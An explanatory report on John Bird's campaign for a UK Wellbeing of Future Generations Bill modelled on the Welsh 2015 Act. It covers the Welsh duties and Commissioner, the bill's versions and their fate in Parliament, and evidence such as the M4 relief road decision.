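# John Bird's campaign for a UK future generations law modelled on Wales

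## What does the Welsh Act require, and what can its Commissioner do?

John Bird founded the Big Issue, a magazine that people in poverty sell on the street, and sits in the House of Lords as a crossbencher, a member with no party. Since 2019 he has put successive versions of a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill before the UK Parliament. In *Labour has got behind poverty prevention so should support my bill* (November 2026), he was still asking the government to back it. The bill adapts an existing Welsh law.

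The National Assembly for Wales, now called the Senedd (Welsh Parliament), passed the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* (the Welsh Act) after a 2014 public conversation called "The Wales We Want". The conversation informed the drafting, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review of the law ten years on by the Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee. Derek Walker, the current Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, also credits the teachings of the Iroquois in his *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). The Act received royal assent on 29 April 2015, and its main duties took effect on 1 April 2016.

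### The goals and the duty

The Act sets seven national aims, the well-being goals, and gives each a short legal description.

| Goal | What it covers |
|---|---|
| A prosperous Wales | An innovative, low-carbon economy that respects environmental limits, with a skilled population and fair work |
| A resilient Wales | A biodiverse natural environment with working ecosystems, able to adapt to change |
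| A healthier Wales | The best possible physical and mental well-being, and an understanding of which choices benefit future health |
| A more equal Wales | People can fulfil their potential whatever their background, including their socio-economic circumstances |
| A Wales of cohesive communities | Attractive, safe, viable and well-connected places |
| A Wales of vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language | Protection for culture, heritage and the language; participation in the arts, sport and recreation |
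| A globally responsible Wales | Attention to whether action taken for Wales may also help the rest of the world |

The 2015 text had "decent work" under the first goal. A later statute, summarised in Law Wales's *Social Partnership and Public Procurement (Wales) Act 2023*, changed the phrase to "fair work" and required certain public bodies to seek consensus or compromise with their trade unions when setting objectives under the Welsh Act. None of the seven goal descriptions contains the word "poverty", although Bird wants to use the model to tackle it. The Act addresses poverty indirectly, through equality, work and health, and through the clause on prevention.

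The central obligation is the well-being duty in section 3, which requires each public body to "carry out sustainable development". In practice, the body must set and publish well-being objectives that are "designed to maximise its contribution" to each of the seven goals, and take "all reasonable steps" to meet them. A health board's objectives must therefore address the culture goal as well as the health goal. Public bodies, not ministers, write these objectives, and the Act does not rank the goals for cases where they conflict.

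A body must publish a statement alongside its objectives, explaining why they will contribute to the goals, what steps it will take and by when, and how it will allocate resources to those steps each year. It then reports annually on progress, and it pays for all of this itself.

The body must also do these things in accordance with the sustainable development principle, which means seeking to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Section 5 sets out five considerations for applying this principle, known in Wales as the five ways of working. Long-term thinking means balancing today's needs against tomorrow's, especially where a short-term measure may do lasting damage. Integration means considering how an objective affects the seven goals, the body's other objectives and the objectives of other bodies. Involvement means bringing in people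 with an interest in the goals and making sure they reflect the diversity of the population. Collaboration means considering how working with others, or joining up the body's own departments, could help. Prevention means considering how "deploying resources to prevent problems occurring or getting worse" may contribute to meeting objectives.

That last consideration, prevention, is the closest to Bird's campaign, but the Act only requires a body to "take account of" the five ways. On a plain reading, a council that seriously considers prevention and then spends its money on an immediate crisis has met section 5's requirement on that point. The Act reserves no share of any budget for preventative spending.

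### Who does what

The Act applies to a list of named bodies and types of body: the Welsh Ministers, councils, health boards, fire and rescue authorities, national park authorities, the environmental regulator Natural Resources Wales, the national library and museum, and others. Ministers can add to the list, but only bodies with public functions. They added eight in 2024, bringing the total to 56. Minnis (2026) explains in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for the Senedd's research service, that the total is now 55 because a company for digital public services moved back into the Welsh Government in March 2026. The list includes no UK government departments, so the Act does not cover the benefits system, which Westminster runs, or the police, though they can be invited to local meetings.

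The Act creates a public services board for each council area. Each board's four statutory members are the council, the local health board, the fire and rescue authority and Natural Resources Wales. The board must also invite ministers, the chief constable, the police and crime commissioner, probation services and at least one body that represents voluntary organisations. It assesses well-being in its area, then publishes a local well-being plan within a year of each round of council elections. While drafting the plan, it must ask the Commissioner for advice. The Commissioner has 14 weeks to give this advice in writing, and the board must publish it alongside the plan. Community councils with income or spending of at least £200,000 a year for three years running must also take reasonable steps towards fulfilling the plan.

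A board's functions legally belong to its members, who act jointly, and it has no staff or budget of its own. Boards may merge. Minnis counts 13 after mergers across 14 council areas, but the Commissioner's annual report gives the number as 12.

Welsh Ministers are themselves a public body under the Act and must set their own objectives within six months of each Senedd election. They also run the national system for measuring progress, which includes publishing national indicators (currently 50) and milestones for them. They publish a report on progress towards the goals every year and a report on future trends after each election. They also issue the statutory guidance that other bodies must take into account.

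The Auditor General for Wales must examine every body on the list at least once in each electoral cycle and report to the Senedd at least a year before the next election. The examination covers only whether the body followed the sustainable development principle when it set its objectives and took steps to meet them. The Commissioner is responsible for monitoring whether bodies meet their objectives. The two roles are so close that the two offices have signed a memorandum of understanding about how they divide the work. The Auditor General told the Senedd committee that, starting from scratch, "you wouldn't necessarily, I think, design the duties as they are".

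### The Commissioner

Sophie Howe, whose work Bird holds up as an example, was the first Commissioner, from 2016 to 2023. Derek Walker has held the office since 1 March 2023. Welsh Ministers appoint the Commissioner for a single seven-year term after consulting a Senedd committee, and can dismiss a Commissioner who is unfit, unable or unwilling to do the job. The Act disqualifies sitting politicians, including members of the House of Lords such as Bird.

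Under section 18, the Commissioner's general duty is to promote the sustainable development principle and, to that end, to "monitor and assess" how far public bodies are meeting their well-being objectives. In promoting the principle, the Commissioner must "act as a guardian" of future people's ability to meet their needs and encourage public bodies to give more weight to the long-term effects of their actions. Section 19 allows the Commissioner to advise, assist, encourage good practice, raise awareness and carry out research. Before each Senedd election, the Commissioner must also publish a Future Generations Report on the improvements that bodies should make. Bodies must take that report into account when they set their objectives, but they do not have to reply formally to ordinary advice.

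Section 20 goes further. It allows the Commissioner to review how far a public body, in carrying out the well-being duty, protects the interests of later generations by considering the "long term impact" of its actions. The review may look at

- the steps the body has taken, or proposes to take, to meet its objectives;
- how far it is meeting them;
- whether it set its objectives and took its steps in accordance with the sustainable development principle.

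When reviewing a public body, the Commissioner can demand relevant information, which the body must supply unless another law forbids it. The Commissioner can also make recommendations about the steps the body takes and how it sets its objectives, and must publish a report of the review and send it to Welsh Ministers. One review can cover several bodies. Walker's *Section 20 Review* (2026), on energy policy, covers six councils and four corporate joint committees (regional partnerships).

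Under section 22, a body "must take all reasonable steps to follow the course of action" in a section 20 recommendation, unless it is satisfied that there is good reason not to, or it decides on an alternative. Either way it must publish a response, with its reasons if it declines. The body itself judges whether its reason is good, and the exception for an alternative course does not require the alternative to be as effective. People often say that bodies are free to disregard recommendations, and Walker himself told the Senedd committee that they are "not required to deliver on those recommendations". That fairly describes where a determined body can end up, although the legal starting point is compliance.

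Marie Brousseau-Navarro, Walker's deputy, described three types of commissioner to the committee. Regulators, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner and the Information Commissioner, set legal standards and check that organisations meet them. Champions, such as the Children's Commissioner and the Older People's Commissioner, help a particular group protect its rights, usually with the backing of a declaration of rights. Promoters encourage and advise. Brousseau-Navarro classed the Future Generations Commissioner as a promoter, which Walker called "the weakest type of Commissioner role".

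These categories are the office's own and do not appear in the Act, but they fit its text reasonably well. The word "guardian" in section 18 sounds like a champion's role, but the Act contains no declaration of rights for future people, and they cannot bring the Commissioner a complaint. The section's other verbs are promote, encourage, monitor and assess. The section 20 power goes somewhat beyond coaching but stops well short of regulation.

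The office is also small. For 2024–25 the Welsh Government provisionally allocated £1,680,000, the same as the year before, and the Commissioner asked for £1,910,600, citing inflation and the eight new bodies. Professor Calvin Jones told the Senedd committee that the office had £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion. The civil service union PCS reports a similar figure for total spending, £27.5 billion, in *Welsh Government confirms final Budget for 2026–27*. On these numbers the office costs five or six pence for every £1,000 of public money, or about £30,000 a year for each body it monitors. Ministers set its funding and must approve its staff numbers, even though they are among the bodies it reviews.

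### A hypothetical case: the road or the buses

Suppose that a Welsh council has £20 million for transport and two proposals, a bypass around its main town or a better bus network across the county. (The case is invented.)

The Act matters before either proposal reaches a meeting, because the council has already had to publish its objectives. Suppose one objective is that, within ten years, residents without a car will be able to reach work and a hospital. The council must take all reasonable steps towards that, which favours the buses. An objective about attracting employers to the town might have favoured the road instead. If the local public services board has put transport in its well-being plan, the council, as a member, must also take reasonable steps towards the board's objective.

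Officers then apply the five ways of working. For the long term, they compare a bypass that eases congestion soon but commits the council to decades of maintenance, and perhaps to more traffic, with buses that need a subsidy every year. Integration means considering the other goals, since the road may help trade but harm a woodland, and the health board has its own objectives on air quality and missed appointments. The council has to involve people who reflect the area's diversity, so consulting only motorists would be poor practice. Collaboration would mean working with neighbouring councils and Transport for Wales, which is itself a body under the Act. Prevention could support either option, since a bus may keep someone in a job and a bypass may prevent crashes on the high street.

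Nothing in this exercise dictates an answer. Suppose that the council chooses the bypass, and that its papers barely mention the people without cars.

The Auditor General may examine whether the council applied the principle in taking this step, which is a separate question from whether the road is good value for money. The Commissioner may write to advise a rethink, and the council may take no action. The Commissioner may then open a section 20 review, obtain the council's papers, and publish a recommendation that it compare the two schemes again with carless residents taking part. The council must then make the comparison, publish a reason for refusing, such as that delay would mean losing the contractor's price, or announce an alternative, such as a single new bus route to the hospital.

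If the council ignores the recommendation and publishes nothing, it breaks section 22. The Act sets no fine for this, and the Commissioner cannot cancel the decision and has no express power to take the council to court. The Senedd committee has recommended that the Welsh Government consider adding a power to bring legal challenges. The Act also gives residents no enforceable rights against the council. Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, described this to the committee as an "intentional policy choice".

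That leaves judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The academic Caer Smyth told the committee that the duties to take account of the five ways of working and of ministers' guidance look open to such a challenge, but are procedural. A judge would check whether the council had considered the residents without cars, not whether buses were the better choice. If a resident won, the council would normally have to make the decision again, and it could still choose the bypass.

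## How did Bird turn the Welsh Act into a UK bill, and what happened to it?

Most of the version of the bill that John Bird put to the House of Lords in 2021 came from the Welsh Act. He told peers that it was "nicked", or "stolen from our Welsh colleagues and made slightly different", in the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021). Bird added a right for any person to take a public body to the High Court for failing in its duties to future generations, against the advice in the paper he had used for the drafting.

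### The drafting and the campaign

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers that Bird co-chaired, produced *Lessons for a UK Future Generations Bill* in 2019. While preparing the paper, the group consulted the Welsh Commissioner's office in May, and Sophie Howe took part in a roundtable on 4 June. The paper goes through the Welsh Act part by part, with suggestions for a UK version beside each. A note added on 21 October 2019 records that Bird had used the paper to draft his bill.

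Howe reported that the Act had emboldened officials who already wanted to think long term. Her office strongly advised basing any UK goals on a broad public consultation, as Wales had done, and complained that the Commissioner lacked power and resources.

The group took up the consultation but was wary of adding powers. It had looked at similar institutions in Finland, Hungary, Israel, Singapore and elsewhere, and concluded that those with a veto did not last long. It wrote that giving a UK commissioner significantly more power than Howe had would "likely be a mistake". It suggested a commission of several people as an alternative to a single commissioner, because the Israeli office had depended too heavily on one personality. It also wanted officials to have less paperwork than in Wales, so it proposed applying the duties to a body's strategic work but not its smaller decisions. The group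 thought a UK bill needed neither well-being goals nor public services boards if its only purpose was to tackle short-termism.

Bird's bill kept the Welsh Act's well-being goals but omitted its public services boards. He first proposed a single commissioner, then replaced that role with a commission. His approach to paperwork and enforcement was roughly the opposite of what the group proposed.

Outside Parliament, a campaign called Today for Tomorrow promoted the bill. Ormston (2019), in *Today for Tomorrow*, announced the support of the Carnegie UK Trust, a charity that works on well-being policy, nine days after the first version appeared. The APPG on Limits to Growth, another all-party group, counted more than 70 MPs who had signalled support by the time the bill reached the Commons in March 2020. That month, Bird told the Lords he wanted a movement that would "sweep the Government along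 with us".

### Three designs compared

In *Back to the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2020), the barrister Gethin Thomas wrote that the key definitions in the earlier bill, as it stood in spring 2020, were identical in substance to the Welsh ones. The October 2019 text had listed the goals, but by March 2020 the bill instead set out a process for choosing them. The long title in UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020) shows what else that version covered, and the full 2021–22 text is in UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]*.

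| Feature | Welsh Act | 2019–21 bill | 2021–22 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals | The Act itself lists seven | A public consultation and citizens' assembly recommend them; regulations give them effect | The Secretary of State, by regulations, after a "national conversation" |
| Guardian | One Commissioner | One commissioner | A commission of several people |
| Impact assessments | No general requirement | For proposed policy changes | For changes in spending, tax or policy, looking at least 25 years ahead |
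| Preventative spending | A factor to consider; no separate accounts | Yearly report, in four categories | Yearly report, in three categories, with reasons if the share has not risen |
| Company reporting | None | Medium-sized and large companies | None |
| Office for Budget Responsibility (the UK's fiscal forecaster) | No role | None in the long title | Tracks milestones and advises the Treasury on risks to future generations |
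| Forecasting report | Future trends report after each election | Trends report, plus a 25-year risk assessment | One report combining the two |
| Joint committee of both Houses | None | Yes, with functions left unspecified | Six peers and six MPs, who may examine bills and propose amendments |
| Citizens' panel | None | No standing panel in the long title | At least 50 residents, to advise the commission |
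| Legal enforcement | Judicial review only | Any person may sue; a court may impose a fine | Any person or the commission may go to court; a court may impose a fine |

The row on preventative spending matters most to Bird's own cause. The all-party group credited him with an analysis in which 80 per cent of public spending on poverty goes on emergencies and continuing problems, and only 20 per cent on prevention or cure. His bill would have made every public body produce similar figures for its own spending. Carnegie UK's *Today for Tomorrow* (2024) explains that the earlier version sorted spending into primary, secondary and tertiary prevention and "acute spending". The 2021–22 text has three classes: money that creates conditions in which a problem is less likely, money that stops an existing problem from getting worse, and money that only manages the effects. Under that scheme a hostel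 bed would probably be acute spending, and advice that keeps a tenant from eviction would fall into one of the other two classes. But each body would classify its own spending and could use estimates where it had no accounts, so a finance department under pressure could raise its preventative share by relabelling. The bill sets no minimum share, and a body whose share had not risen would only have to publish its reasons.

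The bill also made the duty stricter than in Wales. A Welsh body must take "all reasonable steps" to meet its objectives, whereas clause 6 of the 2021–22 bill requires "meeting" them. Baroness Andrews, a Labour peer, had already welcomed the removal of the reasonableness test from the earlier version. Read literally, clause 6 would put a council in breach if it tried hard and failed. A cautious council would then have reason to choose objectives it was certain to meet, although the same clause requires it to maximise its contribution to every goal.

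Clause 7 keeps the five ways of working and adds two more, long-term planning and managing emerging risks. Both follow suggestions in the all-party group's paper.

### The objections, and how Bird's side met them

The government opposed the bill in both second-reading debates, where a House considers a bill's principle. Lord True, the Cabinet Office minister who replied each time, said in March 2020 that it was too broad and that ministers had reservations about a new public body and new duties (Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020)). He gave fuller reasons in June 2021, saying that the government created new arm's-length bodies only where no viable alternative existed, and that a commission might let departments "off the hook" by doing their long-term thinking for them. He also said that its members, who would serve for seven years, might "embed a particular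 view of the future", which he thought was a matter for Parliament to debate.

The 2021–22 text partly addresses the point about departments, since clause 38 gives an existing minister in each one a duty to promote the interests of future generations. The bill was also milder towards Parliament than its critics suggested. Lord Moylan, a Conservative, called it "avowedly anti-democratic", but clause 4 excludes both Houses from its duties, and the joint committee's only power over a bill would have been to propose amendments. Ministers and their departments, however, would have been answerable in court.

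True also argued that the Treasury's Green Book, its guidance on appraising public spending, already made officials weigh wider social value. Lord Whitty, a Labour supporter of the bill, had said in 2020 that the Green Book was part of the problem because it discounts future benefits. He said that at the standard rate of 3.5 per cent, £1,000 of benefit five years away counts as £700, and a benefit 20 years away counts for almost nothing. The correct values are about £840 after five years and £500 after 20; £700 is close to what the Treasury's old 8 per cent rate would give. Whitty still had a point, because halving a benefit that arrives in 20 years puts preventative schemes at a substantial disadvantage. But the 2021–22 bill would not have changed the discount rate.

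Lord Howarth of Newport, a Labour peer, thought the law had done good in Wales but had constitutional doubts about the UK version. He called it "highly centralising", asked who would hold such a powerful commissioner to account, and complained that it "thrusts yet more greatness on the judges". The later version keeps the judges' role but addresses accountability reasonably well. It replaces the single commissioner with a group that answers in public to a citizens' panel, and it lets the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, examine how well the group uses its money.

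In the same speech, Howarth listed artificial intelligence among the "looming existential risks" that democracies might be unable to address. The earlier bill's trends report was to cover "existential threats". The 2021–22 version would require an assessment of "high-impact, low-probability risks" over at least 25 years, wording that is broad enough to include AI but does not name it. The all-party group had named AI in its paper, whereas Bird's opening speeches in both debates were about poverty, housing and mental health.

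Baroness Brady, a Conservative, objected to the clause on companies. She said businesses were already practised at writing social responsibility reports, and another one would add to the compliance burden without changing how they behaved. She preferred pressure from investors and pension savers. Bird dropped the requirement from the next version, along with the provisions on public contracts. Lord Aberdare, who had found the Welsh process useful as a trustee of the National Library of Wales, urged Bird to begin with fewer organisations and a much simpler bill. Even without the companies, the 2021–22 text still ran to 44 clauses and two schedules. It covered public bodies in general, while the Welsh Act applied to 44 named bodies at the time.

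Lord Walney supported the bill's aims but had doubts about the impact assessments, which he thought were a blunt tool that often adds work for stretched public bodies without improving results. The bill lets a body skip an assessment if it publishes its reasons. A body that did this routinely would avoid most of the extra work, but the assessments would then achieve very little.

Baroness Garden, for the Liberal Democrats, worried about who would choose the commission. She said that prime ministerial appointments had distorted other bodies and that these could turn out "overwhelmingly party political". Clause 24 contains more protection than she acknowledged. The Prime Minister would have to consult the leaders of the devolved governments. The relevant parliamentary committees, including the new joint committee, would have to hold hearings and recommend the candidates, and both Houses would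 have to approve them. A government with a Commons majority could still expect to win the vote there, but it could not count on the support of the Lords or of every committee.

The most substantial defence of the bill came from Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd (not the barrister quoted earlier), who had chaired the Commission on Justice in Wales. He thought the Welsh Act's duties might be too vague to enforce and that it lacked a proper mechanism for enforcing them. He argued that a law needs specific duties and a court that can uphold them if it is to be more than an aspiration, or else "the short term and the pressures of the electoral cycle will triumph". He thought Bird's bill supplied both, because its duties could be made specific, either in the objectives or through the commission's recommendations, and the High Court could enforce them.

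True replied that it was hard to see how enforcement would work in practice. Baroness Finlay, who lives and works in Wales and supported the bill, said the lack of enforcement there "has not stopped the legislation changing thinking". Gethin Thomas liked the enforcement clauses but expected practical difficulties with a right to sue over such a loosely defined obligation.

The bill's text gives the doubters some support. If the invented council from the previous section were in England and chose the bypass again, the 2021–22 bill would require it to publish an assessment reaching at least 25 years ahead, or explain why it had not. A resident without a car could ask the commission to investigate or go straight to the High Court, normally within a year. If the court found a breach, it could make any order within its powers that it thought just and could fine the council. It is odd that the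 fine would go to the commission, since the court would consult the commission's own guidance before imposing it.

But the new right to sue covers only two duties, setting and meeting objectives (clause 6) and following recommendations (clause 29). It excludes the impact assessments and spending reports, which are the bill's most specific requirements and the easiest for a judge to check. A council that published neither would face ordinary judicial review, much as in Wales. Clause 29 also keeps the Welsh exceptions, so a council could still decline a recommendation.

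Lord Thomas was right that the bill had an enforcement mechanism and the Welsh Act did not. Whether the bill's duties were specific enough to enforce would have depended on how precisely each body wrote its own objectives. A court could judge whether a body had met an objective such as "Residents without a car will reach a hospital within an hour by 2035", but it would have almost no basis for judging "we will improve connectivity".

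### What happened to each version

Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb, a Green peer, introduced the first version of the bill on Bird's behalf on 21 October 2019, according to Parallel Parliament's *Well-being of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2019). The general election that December stopped it, and Bird introduced a new one on 8 January 2020. It had its second reading on 13 March and went no further, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2019-21*. On 24 March the Green MP Caroline Lucas introduced a companion bill in the Commons under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a proposed law. Her bill did not become law either.

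The 2021–22 bill went furthest. Bird introduced it on 20 May 2021, and 36 people spoke at its second reading on 25 June, most of them in favour. Several had reservations that they meant to pursue in committee, where peers go through a bill clause by clause, and True promised to examine the Welsh evidence there. But no peer had tabled an amendment by 10 November, so the House agreed to skip the committee stage. The bill passed its third reading on 4 February 2022 without a vote, after three short speeches in its favour, and Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022) records no reply from the government on its merits. The Lords approved the bill although nobody had tested its enforcement clauses or costed the new bodies.

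The bill then went to the Commons, where a private member's bill without government support has little chance of getting time. Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2021-22* lists a second reading for 6 May 2022, but the bill fell when the parliamentary session ended on 28 April. Lord Brooke, a Labour peer who supported the bill, had predicted in June 2021 that ministers would offer "lovely words of comfort" and that the Commons would not find time for it.

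Simon Fell, the Conservative MP for Barrow and Furness, introduced a similar bill in the Commons in the same week as the Lords second reading. The *Wellbeing of Future Generations (No. 2) Bill* was another from that session. Neither became law.

Bird tried again on 8 July 2022, the date on the text listed in UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022). The long title was unchanged, so the bill still included the commission, the spending reports and the role for the Office for Budget Responsibility. Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2022-23* records that this version did not complete its passage.

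In November 2026, Bird asked the Labour government to support his bill, arguing that a party which had backed poverty prevention should back the bill too. His appeal rested on prevention, one of the ideas he took from Wales. He could also have cited Labour's own record. Its 2019 manifesto had promised a future generations well-being bill, as Lord Watson reminded peers when he spoke for the party in 2021. Lord Collins had told the House in 2020 that the planned Act would cover England and place duties on the health service, public bodies and the government.

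## What does Bird say the Welsh model achieves, and can results be traced to it?

Bird mostly praises the Welsh model for its approach and says little about its results. In 2018 he gave the Commissioner's first annual lecture, in Cardiff, less than three years after the Act's main duties took effect. The Big Issue's *John Bird delivers annual Future Generations lecture in Cardiff* quotes him calling Sophie Howe's work "gold dust" and "even more astute" than the founding of the welfare state. He seems to have meant the scale of the change in thinking, since the Welsh Act gives residents nothing to claim, whereas the welfare state gave people pensions and hospital treatment.

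The Big Issue, the magazine Bird founded, made stronger claims for the Act than he did. Its report of the lecture stated that the Act "has had an impact on" poverty, ill health, poor air quality and low-quality jobs, without giving an example. The report also said that a quarter of people in Wales were in relative poverty, at a public cost of £3.6 billion a year. The following year, the reporter of the magazine's *Lord John Bird launches bid to create a new Future Generations Act* called the legislation "so successful in Wales". Bird himself said in that article, "Where Wales has led, let us follow". He admired Wales for finding the time and the desire to change how it dealt with the future, and that praise did not depend on the Act having yet reduced poverty.

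Bird named no specific result from Wales in his speeches on the 2021–22 bill, which are collected in Parallel Parliament's *All 3 Lord Bird contributions to the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2021). He told peers that a new MP had asked him what his bill would do for a constituent in trouble. He had answered "Nothing", then asked her what would have happened if her predecessors had tackled the problem earlier.

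### The argument from hindsight

Bird joked that he could rename his proposal the "Hindsight Bill". His central argument is that many present problems began with laws made without looking far enough ahead, and that a body responsible for looking ahead would have challenged those laws.

Bird's most frequent example is the closure of mental hospitals in the 1980s. In the debate in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020), he imagined a future generations commission telling ministers "you can't do this". He had visited relatives in the old asylums and thought the places horrible, but he objected to closing them with so little to replace them. By his estimate, about half of the people the Big Issue worked with in 1991 were mentally ill. A commission would have had to foresee only that "care in the community" would not get enough money. This was possible, since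 Bird recalls that he and others predicted full streets and prisons at the time. But his recollection is awkward for his case, because it means ministers had the warning and closed the hospitals anyway. An official body might have made the warning harder to ignore, but it could not have paid for the missing services.

The Rent Act 1965 would have been much harder to judge. It protected tenants and let tribunals settle rents, which Bird, then a young father, thought "absolutely brilliant". On his account, landlords then sold their properties, poorer households turned to social housing, and councils had to reserve it for the most desperate, so estates lost their social mix. An economist in 1965 might well have predicted that some landlords would sell, but predicting the rest would have meant forecasting house prices, council building and allocation rules for decades. Bird offered no evidence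 that the Act was the main cause of what followed. Tenants in 1965 also needed protection from landlords like Peter Rachman, who Bird said took people's doors off. A sensible adviser would probably have recommended keeping the protection and building more council homes, which again depends on the Treasury.

Bird also asked whether a country with a future generations law would have charged students to go to university. He blamed the coalition formed in 2010, but students in England had paid fees since 1998, and the coalition raised the limit. His evidence was that he often meets people who are frightened to apply. The Liberal Democrats had campaigned against fees before joining that government, so lack of foresight was not really the problem here either. It is also unclear whether a guardian of future people would have opposed fees, because borrowing to fund universities leaves a debt to later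 taxpayers, and Howe used that kind of argument against a motorway.

Bird thinks all of these cases went wrong. A fair test would also count reforms that turned out well but that a cautious commission would have opposed. Bird attributes the failures to the "law of unintended consequences" and accepts that the politicians responsible usually meant well, but he gives little reason to think that commissioners would have seen what those politicians missed. The hospital closures support the narrower reform of making ministers explain publicly why they are rejecting a warning. The Welsh Act already does this for recommendations under section 20.

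### The results that Howe and her allies cite

The specific claims about Wales come mainly from Howe. In *Interview with inaugural Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, Sophie Howe* (Howe and Nutbeam, 2023), she said that, as a result of the Act, "we've pretty much stopped building roads in Wales". She also named planning policy and the school curriculum as areas of progress, but gave no figures for what either had achieved.

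Howe's most detailed example comes from Cardiff, where the public services board arranged for a public health consultant, Tom Porter, to lead the council's transport strategy. Porter looked for areas with dirty air and low life expectancy, and began moving money towards public transport, walking and cycling there. The link to the Act is fairly direct, because the Act created the board. Howe did not say whether air quality or health in those areas had improved.

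She also mentioned the Welsh basic income pilot, which pays £1,600 a month to young people leaving care. Howe had been an early advocate of the policy, and her office commissioned research on it. The evaluation should show how the money affected recipients, but not whether ministers would have run the pilot without the Act.

Howe called the first three years "incredibly turgid" because public bodies carried on as before but described their work in well-being language. Companies that receive government money sign an "economic contract" with commitments on carbon, skills and staff health, but she said nobody was checking whether they kept them. Her openness about these failures makes her a more credible witness, although she was still judging her own work.

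Bird's allies in the Lords offered less evidence. Baroness Andrews said that planning for transport and the environment had changed, but she relied on Howe's own reports. Baroness Finlay, who chaired the governors of Cardiff Metropolitan University, said that the Act served as "an internal checklist" for decisions. She also cited the Welsh minimum price for alcohol as a policy that protects future generations. But she noted that Scotland had adopted one too, and it did so without an equivalent of the Welsh Act.

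Anyone who credits the Act with a result has to estimate what Welsh governments would have done without it. Comparing Wales before and after 2016 does not isolate the Act's effect, because the Brexit referendum came less than three months after the main duties took effect and the pandemic followed. England and Scotland are imperfect comparisons because they have different governments and budgets. The eight bodies that ministers added to the Act in 2024 may offer a better comparison. Researchers could check whether those bodies' spending and decisions changed after they joined, relative to bodies that the Act already covered, though the group is small and ministers did not choose it at random. The Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee said value for money was difficult to assess and the government's position on evaluation was unclear.

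The best evidence on a single decision is usually the written record of who argued what and the reasons the minister gave. That record is unusually full for the M4 relief road, which Howe described to AB magazine as "the big test for us".

### The M4 relief road, 2016 to 2019

The M4 narrows at Newport to pass through the Brynglas Tunnels. Engineers designed them for 30,000 vehicles a day, and they now carry more than 75,000, according to Peters in *Plaid rules out Newport M4 relief road as minister promises 'balanced package'*. Officials had been proposing a relief road since the early 1990s. The black route, the version that went to a public inquiry in 2017, was a six-lane motorway about 14 miles long, though Howe remembered it in 2023 as 30 miles. It would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a landscape of drainage channels with legally protected wildlife. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked*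 (2019) gives the cost as £1.57 billion in 2019 prices, and ministers had already spent £114 million on developing it.

Howe wrote to the minister responsible, Ken Skates, in June 2016 and then gave evidence to the inquiry. In her written statement, *Summary Proof of Evidence of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (Howe, 2017), she asked for proof that ministers had used the five ways of working from the start and had not "retrofitted" them to a decision they had already made. She said they had barely examined public transport or better traffic control as alternatives. She also argued that the road would do nothing for the quarter of households in south-east Wales, mostly poorer ones, that had no car, and that future generations would repay the borrowing. The government's witness maintained that the plan had followed all five ways.

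The two sides also disagreed about what the Act means. The government's barrister argued that it allows trade-offs between goals. In a letter to the inspector, Howe (2017), in *The M4 Corridor Around Newport Public Local Inquiry*, replied that economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being must count equally and that "One pillar cannot override the others". Read strictly, that would rule out many projects, since most large ones do some harm. That reading is also hard to reconcile with section 5, under which public bodies must consider steps that help one objective but "may be detrimental to meeting another". Howe's argument from the sustainable development principle was stronger. Clark (2018), in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*, reported that the government's closing submission rejected her suggestion of a conflict with the Act as "wholly unwarranted".

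The inspector recommended building the road. He found a "compelling case" for it and expected it to be at least sound value for money. He also thought that new habitat would more than make up for the ecological damage in the medium term, and that none of the objectors' main alternatives was better. Howe published a report on other ways to spend the money in September 2018, but the inquiry had closed in March.

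Mark Drakeford, the First Minister, rejected the recommendation on 4 June 2019. His decision letter, *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport* (Drakeford, 2019), gives two separate reasons. First, the cabinet had concluded in April that the cost would have an unacceptable effect on other capital spending. There was therefore no prospect of building the road soon, and he could not justify forcing owners to sell land for it. Second, he would have refused even if the money had been available, because he gave more weight than the inspector had to the damage to the Levels. Drakeford listed the government's well-being objectives among the matters he had considered, but neither reason depends on a finding that the road would have breached the Act.

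The letter also covers the road's likely effect on poverty. According to the government's equality assessment, the road would moderately benefit lone parents, economically inactive people and those in deprivation, while doing the minimum would moderately harm them. This contradicted Howe's argument that poorer households without cars would gain nothing. Drakeford accepted that refusing the road could hold back equality of opportunity, but did not think this justified approving it. He refused it, as Howe wanted, for reasons other than its effect on poorer households.

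Howe had got the outcome she wanted and praised the "brave decision", but she had not won the legal argument. Clark (2019) reports in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* that Howe arranged a meeting with the government later that month about "fundamental differences" over how to interpret the law.

The change of leader explains the road's cancellation at least as much as the Act does. The Denbighshire Free Press reported that Labour had promised the road in its 2016 manifesto under Carwyn Jones, and that Drakeford left it out of his leadership manifesto before he succeeded Jones in December 2018. The Act was in force under both men, and Jones's ministers argued that it permitted the road. By the time Drakeford cancelled the road, its estimated cost had risen, and the government had declared a climate emergency a few weeks earlier. Three years of public objections from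 a statutory Commissioner probably made the cancellation easier to defend, and may have helped to change opinion within the government. The Act would then be one influence among several, which is less than Howe claimed for it in 2023.

### The road returns in 2026

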